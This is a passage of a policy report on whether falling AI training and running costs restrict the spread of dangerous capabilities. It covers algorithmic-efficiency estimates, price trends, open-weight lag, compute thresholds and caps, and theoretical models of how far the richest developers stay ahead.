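# Whether falling AI costs limit the risks of AI or call for separate limits

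## What it would mean for cost to bound risk

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cost more to build every year, but systems that only match last year's best get cheaper to build or run, so more people can have them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how this affects the dangers of AI. Some expect economics to limit the dangers, because the strongest systems stay with a few rich developers and because people who defend computer networks or public health get better tools too. Others expect a dangerous ability to reach almost anyone within a few years of its first appearance, and they want governments to directly limit computing power or the abilities of AI systems.

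### Where the costs come from

Developers train an AI model by passing very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm changes these numbers little by little until the model's outputs improve. This takes computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The first and largest stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds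 of millions of dollars.

Running a finished model is called inference, and somebody pays for it each time the model does a task. Inference needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The expense of training therefore keeps a capability from others only while they cannot get the finished model.

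There are legal ways to obtain a capable model. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with the hardware can then download such an open-weight model, run it and change it. The developer cannot recall it afterwards. Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one, but it can spread the best model's capabilities even when its developer keeps the parameters secret.

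Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier models, the most capable at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that their training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It also reports that by 2026 a developer could reproduce, for less than ten million dollars, a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. Replication gets cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and algorithms become more efficient, reaching the same performance with less training compute. For inference, too, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, although much of the progress in top scores came from models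 that cost more to use.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Cost bounds risk" can mean at least three things, and they need different facts to be true.

The simplest way cost could bound risk is by making a dangerous capability so expensive that few organisations can have it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that this gives temporary protection. Dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so the largest investors in compute will tend to encounter them first, and governments that oversee those investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Scarcity would protect people for longer only if the capability required an expensive model and the finished model stayed with its developer, without being stolen, distilled or deliberately released. Some worrying capabilities don't require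 an expensive model. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues note that biological tools of this sort could matter a great deal to someone developing a weapon.

For cost to limit risk, it would above all have to stay high. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor uranium because a bomb still takes a lot of it, highly enriched. If the amount needed had kept shrinking, they would have ended up inspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a given AI task does keep shrinking. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming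 chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. High costs therefore restrict access to the newest capabilities, but only temporarily for each one.

According to the leadership claim, all this is true but does no harm, because the leading developers will stay ahead. The efficiency gains that let a small group catch up with an old model also let the richest developers train a better one. By the time criminals can train a model that finds flaws in software, a leading company should have a stronger model that has already found those flaws, and somebody should have fixed them. Pilz and colleagues offer this as a possibility and name biotechnology as a field where it may fail. Toner has heard people argue it outright and thinks it can work "to some extent in some cases".

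Cost limits risk in this way only if several conditions hold. The leaders must keep a lead in the ability that matters, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on whether the ability has a ceiling. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a larger computer gives no further advantage against human players. The lead must also provide protection. A very capable model for predicting proteins may still find no cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Even where a cure or vaccine exists, making it and getting it to a whole population may be much harder than releasing the pathogen (*Small models, big threats*, 2026). The leaders also have little time. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on tests of cyber ability matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In that time, the leaders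 would have to find a flaw, and the hospitals and power companies that run the faulty software would have to install the fix. Finally, the leaders must be willing to help and must have their own systems under control.

The shared-tools claim drops the leader from the argument. It holds that cheap AI is harmless because defenders get the same AI as attackers. For example, a hospital's technicians can scan its software with the model that a criminal would use to break in. The claim depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers or defenders in a given field, which Bengio and colleagues call uncertain for cyberattacks. Attackers may have the advantage even when both sides have the same tools, because an intruder may need only one neglected machine while the hospital has to look after all of them. The hospital may also take months to adopt a tool that a criminal adopts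 in an afternoon. The claim also assumes that society can absorb the attacks that succeed, which is plausible for most fraud but much less so for an engineered epidemic.

Once performance stops improving, or further improvement stops mattering, the leaders no longer have a much better model to defend with. They may still be able to run more copies, as Pilz and colleagues observe, but safety then depends mostly on whether the capability itself favours attack over defence.

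### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two policy targets within "advanced AI", and much confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most capable at the time. A government that wants to follow or slow a race between states or companies to build the most advanced AI has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on the few organisations that run the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known pathogen. The number of people and machines to watch for this target grows every year, because the level stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls.

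Export controls on chips can reduce how many organisations build clusters of hundreds of thousands of processors but, in Toner's example, they cannot stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. She would therefore rather use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defences than try to prevent its spread permanently.

Her distinction fits pathogens better than computer networks, though she puts attacks on critical infrastructure in the fixed category too. A known virus stays the same from year to year, but a power grid's operators repair flaws and install new defences, which may raise the skill an intruder needs. Fogelson and colleagues similarly observe that some harms depend on quantities with no set level, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach or the ability to adapt to active defenders. For such harms, a leader's advantage matters more than it does against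 a pathogen.

### Thresholds and caps

People who want direct limits use the word "limit" for several different rules. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites both thresholds. Both were designed to let developers exceed them if they take on the duties.

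A compute cap is an amount of computation that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls such caps "strict" thresholds and distinguishes them from "regulated" ones in proposals for international agreements. The strict thresholds span a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes both kinds. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, which sixteen high-end chips can perform in about a week.

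All these rules use compute as a stand-in for ability, and falling costs weaken the connection. Under a fixed cap, ability can still rise as fast as training methods improve. Barnett argues that if better methods allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute than the cap permits, governments must lower the cap and then monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, the approach would fail. He therefore expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research that makes training more efficient.

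A capability cap forbids anyone to build, or to release, a system that can do a certain thing, whatever the system cost. In principle this suits a fixed-capability target better, but someone has to test for the ability, and *Small models, big threats* warns that sound tests take considerable expertise and go out of date quickly. An inspector can count chips before training starts, whereas most tests of ability need a model to examine. By then the forbidden system may already exist, and Barnett doubts that one state could ever prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A ban on release is easier to apply than a ban on building. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on use. These are closer to the European and American compute thresholds than to a cap.

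### Three kinds of risk

Cheaper AI affects different risks differently. The effect is clearest for misuse, the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. When a capability gets cheaper, more people can afford it, including some who will want to hurt others, so the risk rises unless defences improve at the same time.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. High costs at the frontier help in one respect, because they leave few developers to supervise. Falling costs add developers, some of whom will be careless. How much this matters depends on whether a single badly behaved system can cause a catastrophe. On the pessimistic view that Fogelson and colleagues describe, it can, so every additional capable system adds another chance of disaster. If well-behaved systems can together hold a bad one in check, wide access may even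 be protective. Toner leaves this risk out of her argument for adaptation. She writes that people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies or states control abilities that nobody else can obtain, and dictate terms to the rest. Cheap AI reduces this danger wherever an old model is good enough. But where more ability always brings more advantage, the owners of the largest clusters can keep their lead, and the rising cost of frontier models helps them. The leadership claim is hard to reconcile with reducing this danger, because it would have everyone else depend for protection on a developer they cannot match. A cap with exemptions for a few licensed developers would create a similar dependence by law.

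### Which evidence tests which claim

Measuring prices and the frontier lag is the most direct way to test the scarcity claim. The frontier lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in cheap or open-weight models. These measurements also show how long a leader has to act. Most of them, though, track scores rather than capabilities, meaning tasks that a system can carry out in the world. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may partly overstate the fall in the cost of real ability. Experiments that give people a cheap model and a real task can help settle whether it does. If they give the same model to attackers and defenders, they can also test the shared-tools claim.

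For the leadership claim, theoretical models can be used to predict when a lead should last, but not whether it protects anyone. Fogelson and colleagues state that their mathematics does not determine whether the spread of a capability favours attack or defence. Recorded incidents can help answer that question if investigators can tell which model an attacker used and whether a cheaper one would have worked. Older technologies that became cheap offer evidence on all three claims, but only by analogy. Whether law can prolong scarcity after the price has fallen is a separate question, which the record of compute thresholds and export controls answers. Studies of proposed caps estimate what the attempt would cost.

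## Measured price falls and the lag behind the frontier

An expensive capability can become cheap when somebody trains an equivalent model with less compute, a company rents one out at a lower price, or a developer publishes one that anybody can download. Researchers have measured all three, and most find that costs fall fast, but their estimates for training differ by more than a factor of ten.

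### Training an equivalent model

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would have made a classifier as good as AlexNet almost 500 times cheaper to train.

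The standard figure for language models is a threefold fall each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how inspectors could monitor treaties, still uses it. But the figure describes only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, where they teach the model to follow instructions and to reason at length before it answers, so the threefold rate is probably too low now.

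Later progress is hard to follow on any single benchmark, because models soon reach top marks and the test no longer distinguishes them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The paper assumes that a score depends on the model's capability, C, minus the benchmark's difficulty, D, along an S-shaped curve. The score is near zero when the test is far too hard, 50% when C equals D, and near 100% when the test is far too easy.

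To get from capability to efficiency, they related C to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability that a developer gains by multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from almost no fall to about 50-fold. The range is wide largely because k is in an exponent and they estimated it from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. The sixfold fall would become 36-fold if the true k were half their estimate, and about 2.4-fold if it were double.

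A still higher estimate comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The weighted mean of the slopes is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

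In one example from the analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning, so users pay more per answer even though the price per word is similar. That extra expense offsets some of what Alibaba saved in training.

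### Why the estimates disagree

Distillation explains part of the gap between 3 and 60. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because a student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. MIRI counted them. An Epoch AI newsletter article on software progress mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Whether to count such models depends on what the estimate is for. Somebody copying an existing capability will use any teacher they can get, so an estimate of how fast capabilities spread ought to include distilled models. A developer trying to pass the frontier has no such teacher, so the estimate without distillation is more appropriate there.

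Post-training also pushes the newer estimates up. It raises a model's scores, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they used for it, so researchers tend to count the higher scores without the compute behind them. Newer models also have an unfair advantage on benchmarks, because their developers train them with popular tests in mind and some of the questions leak into the training data.

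Commenters on the MIRI analysis raised these points and others. One objected that it measured progress from wasteful starting points. The critic argued that the developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so overtaking them with less compute is weak evidence of how fast anyone can overtake an efficient leader. The author recalculated without either model. The weighted mean fell from about 60 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded that the two models had not produced the result.

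The spread of the slopes is harder to explain away. Depending on the score level, the yearly fall ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can determine the result. The author agreed that no particular number deserved confidence but noted that even the lower slopes were mostly steeper than threefold. The two also disagreed about reasoning models, which do well partly because they compute for longer on each answer. The critic concluded that training compute no longer measures what an ability costs. The author replied that most tasks cost so little that what matters for misuse is whether a model can do them at all. They disagreed more about method than about pace. The critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author expected 20-fold.

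The Epoch AI article collects estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, with post-training included, is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The article also notes that some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments, researchers found that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older type called an LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains generally grow with scale, a group with a small budget gets less from each new method than a rich developer does, and it will catch up more slowly than the headline rates imply. The evidence for this is still thin, and the researchers had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude to draw conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP.

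### From $100 million to $1 million

Better hardware adds to these savings. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If better methods and data also cut the compute requirement by a factor of g each year, the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 1.3g a year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today will then cost $1 million after log(100) / log(1.3g) years.

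| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, newsletter author's guess | 1.8 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, author's forecast | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.1 |

Hardware improvements alone would take more than 17 years to bring the price down this far, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from g. The wait is 4.8 years at one end of the author's interval in the MIRI analysis and ten months at the other. The waits differ less than the rates do, because a hundredfold fall takes only a few multiplications at any of these rates. On most of the estimates, a government preparing for a capability to become cheap would plan for one to three and a half years, and the difference between the disputed rates of 20-fold and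 60-fold would change its schedule by about four months.

The calculation covers only the final training run, leaving out the salaries, data and failed experiments that a newcomer also has to pay for. It assumes that the rate stays constant, although the steepest measured trends cover much less than two years. It also gives the cost of copying an old model, while developers keep training newer ones. If frontier training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the newest model will cost about $1.7 billion to train by the time the copy costs $1 million at the sixfold rate.

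### The price of using a model

Most people who want an AI capability will never train a model. Many will pay to use a company's model, with the price set per token (a word or piece of a word).

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running an entire benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each benchmark, they fitted the logarithm of the price to the score and the date to estimate how the price of a given score changed over time. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, this price fell 5- to 10-fold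 a year. The SWE-bench Verified result is the least certain because it is based on only 21 prices, compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond.

The price fell 31-fold a year for the top band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the bottom band, so recent capabilities seem to get cheap faster than old ones, at least at first. To find out how much of the overall fall came from technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profits low. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found a remaining fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

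Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending. OpenAI paid about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A new capability can be too expensive for most people even when the model is on sale to everyone. Running costs therefore give the scarcity claim some support, which the training figures don't. But the protection is brief, because if prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a $3,000 task costs between $30 and $120 two years later.

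Prices per token fall more slowly and less regularly when they are not adjusted for quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three tiers by price. Economy models, at less than $0.50 per million input tokens, halved in price every 1.10 years, and mid-priced models every 1.55 years. Flagship models, at more than $5, showed no clear trend. The fits are weak, with Du's curve accounting for 19% of the variation among economy models and 3% among flagships. Sorting by price also hides some of the fall, because a flagship that drops below $5 moves to the middle tier and the flagship series leaves out its price cut. Du also doesn't keep strictly to the boundaries, listing GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship but also using it as the starting point for an example of a mid-tier price path.

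Du's evidence on profits is more useful. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that the high price of reasoning had reflected market power more than the cost of computing. If so, a new competitor can suddenly make a capability much cheaper, and forecasts based on trends in chips and algorithms will not predict the drop.

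*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) holds quality constant and covers a later period, January 2025 to July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale and instead release a better model at a similar price, so an index that follows each model's own price falls by only about 7% a year. When Zhu compares models of equal capability, the price per token falls by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when developers released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. Zhu's constant-quality index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the margin of error allows for a moderate change in either direction.

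A 40% annual fall is a 1.7-fold drop, far less than the 5- to 10-fold annual drop that Gundlach and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers the whole market, as an official price index would, and most buyers don't use the cheapest adequate model. A criminal can, so the price of the cheapest adequate model matters more for misuse. But the lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than earlier studies had reported. The decline may have slowed since 2024, but six flat months are too few to tell.

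The price of a finished task need not fall with the price per token, because newer models often use more tokens. Zhu could not establish that the price of a task had fallen when quality was held equal. This is weak evidence against a fall, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu discusses, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cannot test this estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that define the cheapest options in Emberson and Roodman's data.

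Zhu also checked the benchmarks for leaked questions, and the results are a problem for every study that tracks the price of reaching a fixed score. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed signs of a leak. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of three statistical treatments it roughly halved the capability gains used to calculate the index's fall. Benchmarks can rank models correctly and still exaggerate the differences in capability between them, and the estimated rate of price decline depends on the size of those differences.

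### How far open and small models lag

Price matters less once a developer releases a model's weights for free. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by the method of Ho and colleagues. It found that the lag averaged about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model when it came out in 2024, whereas DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

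Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged the frontier by four months between January and May 2026, a month more than in the earlier study. The gap in scores was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The method changed slightly between the two studies, so the extra month is weak evidence that open developers are falling further behind.

The four-month figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI accepts a match when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. Epoch AI starts counting on the last day when the leading model was not significantly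 ahead, which gives a shorter lag than counting from GPT-5's release. This is a reasonable way to judge how far behind the open developers are. But people preparing defences can start when an ability first appears, so the longer lag, counted from release, is closer to their adaptation buffer.

Many of the best open-weight models need several expensive chips to run, so Epoch AI also examined models that fit on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. With parameters compressed to about half a byte each, and some memory set aside for the text the model is working on, the card can hold a model of up to 40 billion parameters. On most measures, the best models of this size trailed the frontier by six to seven and a half months. On LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, they trailed by just over twelve months but were catching up. The data end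 in August 2025, before much of the recent growth in long-running AI agents. Long tasks are harder to fit on one card, because a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning needs more than twice the working memory that Epoch AI allowed for.

The lag in real work is probably longer than any of these numbers. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers cannot study, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests. It says small models are especially prone to this. The index also leaves out models that leading companies have built but not released, so the true frontier may be further ahead. On cyber tasks, the lag is six to seven months, as described in the previous section, which is longer than the general average.

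Even a lag of eight months to a year is shorter than every waiting time in the training table. Somebody who wants last year's best model has no reason to spend $1 million on training, because a company has usually published something close to it by then. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, and less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European presumption of systemic risk begins, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. At present, a capability stops being scarce when a well-funded developer decides to publish a model that has it. Training costs would determine when everyone else gets the capability only if such developers stopped publishing, and on the estimates above, most small groups would then have to wait another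 year or two.

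## Theoretical models of who gains when AI gets cheaper

When training gets cheaper, a student with a rented chip can do more, and so can the company that already has the best model. Measured prices don't show which of them gains more, so several groups of researchers have built mathematical models to study the question. The models generally imply that more people can reach any given level of performance. They differ on whether the richest developers stay ahead, largely because they measure the lead in different ways.

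### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. They found that large companies would lose only part of their advantage. Their stores of data would no longer keep competitors out, but they would use the better methods too. Pilz and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to compute.

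Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b operations of computing, and those operations produce an AI system with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Performance p depends on investment i through p = f_a(f_h(i)), or p = f_c(i) for short, where f_h depends on hardware prices and f_a on algorithmic efficiency. Performance is measured directly, for example as an image classifier's accuracy. More investment buys more performance, and the whole curve f_c rises each year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

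Because the curve rises, a developer who spends the same amount as before gets higher performance, which is called the performance effect. If the curve is also continuous, a developer can match the old performance with a smaller budget, which is called the access effect. For example, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Because of the access effect, anyone with $5 could reach 93% accuracy in 2021, and because of the performance effect, anyone who still spent $1,000 could get a more accurate classifier than before.

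Who gains more depends on the form of the improvement. Tucker and colleagues describe some improvements as adding the same amount to everyone's data and others as multiplying everyone's data by the same factor. Suppose a company has a million examples and a small group has a thousand. Giving each another 10,000 cuts the company's advantage from 1,000-fold to about 92-fold, but doubling what each has leaves it at 1,000-fold. Later models of compute mostly assume multiplication. A published AI model that anyone can build on works more like addition, so it helps the small group more.

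### How one capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe how access to a single "Capability X" spreads. An AI system gains this capability once its performance passes a certain level. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary actors, such as companies that build AI tools into their products, have moderate budgets, and individuals and academic researchers have very small ones. At first nobody can afford the required performance. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach Capability X first, then the secondary actors, and finally the individuals and academic researchers. By then the large investors have far exceeded the required performance and may have found a new capability that nobody else can build.

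A government that trains its own model is in a similar position to the secondary actors. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that its adversaries may already have a newer one.

The largest investors should be the first to develop dangerous capabilities, but Pilz and colleagues don't claim that these developers will notice them. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly, and without rigorous testing a developer might learn of it only after releasing the model. By then, the head start would be over and no one would have used it. A careful leader also can't prevent a capability from spreading by refusing to use it. If a company shelves a new model because it can't control it, cheaper training will still let others build an equivalent later. A voluntary pause works best while few developers can break it,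 and that number keeps growing as training gets cheaper.

This sequence assumes, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. In practice, leading developers raise their spending, which widens their lead. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

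Leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training details in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Secret methods spread only when they leak, when someone else discovers them, or when employees change companies. Secrecy makes other developers wait longer for Capability X and increases the leader's advantage.

Performance ceilings have the opposite effect. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain on that task. Some ceilings are practical: an app that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands doesn't improve when its speech model learns rare words. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the access effect continues and smaller developers catch up. But a leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. In a contest such as high-speed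 trading, a tiny advantage can also still bring most of the reward.

The third simplification is the least realistic, since people can already rent or download models they could never train. A company that rents out a model can still watch for misuse and cut off access, but it loses that control if it publishes the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. A foreign state, a competitor or a major terrorist group might also steal the parameters.

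Distillation is another shortcut. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a small firm that uses it to avoid the cost of collecting data and then undercuts the larger firm's price. The paper cites Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its Claude models on an industrial scale. The major companies now forbid distillation in their terms of service and are looking for technical ways to stop it. A company can also prevent distillation of its best model, though not theft, by keeping that model to itself. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies do this.

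Because of these shortcuts, the falling cost of training gives only the latest date by which each group can have Capability X, and even that date assumes all groups share the same methods.

### Why a richer developer's lead might shrink

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations, so their model doesn't predict how large the lead will be in any given year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) quantified the lead in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They concluded that even if one developer's spending grows exponentially and another's never grows, the richer developer's advantage eventually almost disappears. They call models trained or run on small budgets "meek".

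Performance is measured by loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both developers start with $1,000. The poorer one spends the same amount on every new model, while the richer one increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the poorer developer and 14-fold for the richer one.

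A published scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, relates loss L to effective compute C:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 represents the part of human text that no model can predict. Everything above it can shrink, but halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute. If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, the gap between the two developers after t years is:

1070 × [(3.9^t C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t C₀)^(−0.155)]

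The gap starts at zero because both developers begin with the same compute. It grows as the richer one pulls ahead, then shrinks because both terms approach zero. With these numbers, the gap is widest after a little over three years. With an older estimate of the scaling law exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, it is widest after about ten years, so the prediction that the gap grows and then shrinks seems more reliable than the timing.

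Gundlach and colleagues also modelled a user with a fixed budget for running models instead of training them, and found that this gap closes much sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, the user can run a model ten times as large, which would normally have taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model in existence and the gap falls to zero, but only if somebody sells or publishes that model.

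Gundlach and colleagues' evidence fits the running-cost version better than the training version. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the result was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing. In the training version, the gap for models with seven billion parameters would be widest around 2027, but the gap in their price data was widest in 2023–2024.

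Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up a tiny share of ordinary text, so learning it lowers a model's loss only slightly, even though the model can now do sums. Their argument applies best to models that imitate a fixed body of human writing. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error or on text written by other models, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the advantage will still shrink for these models.

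### Measures with and without a ceiling

In the follow-up paper, Fogelson and colleagues asked which measures of performance make the gap disappear. They considered any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never gets worse as compute increases. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers always goes to zero, no matter how much faster one developer's compute grows. If some gap persists, they call the measure "mighty".

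Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit, such as a score on a test marked out of 100, is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so each score keeps approaching the highest level that compute can bring. The richer developer gets close to that level first but cannot pass it, so the poorer developer closes the gap.

Suppose an AI system completes a task with probability C/(C + 1000), where C is effective compute in arbitrary units. Two developers start with C = 1. One has a fixed budget, so its compute grows only through better chips and algorithms, by a factor of 4 each year. The other also raises its spending, and its compute grows by a factor of 12 each year. These rates are close to the 3.8 and 11.4 that Fogelson and colleagues take from past trends.

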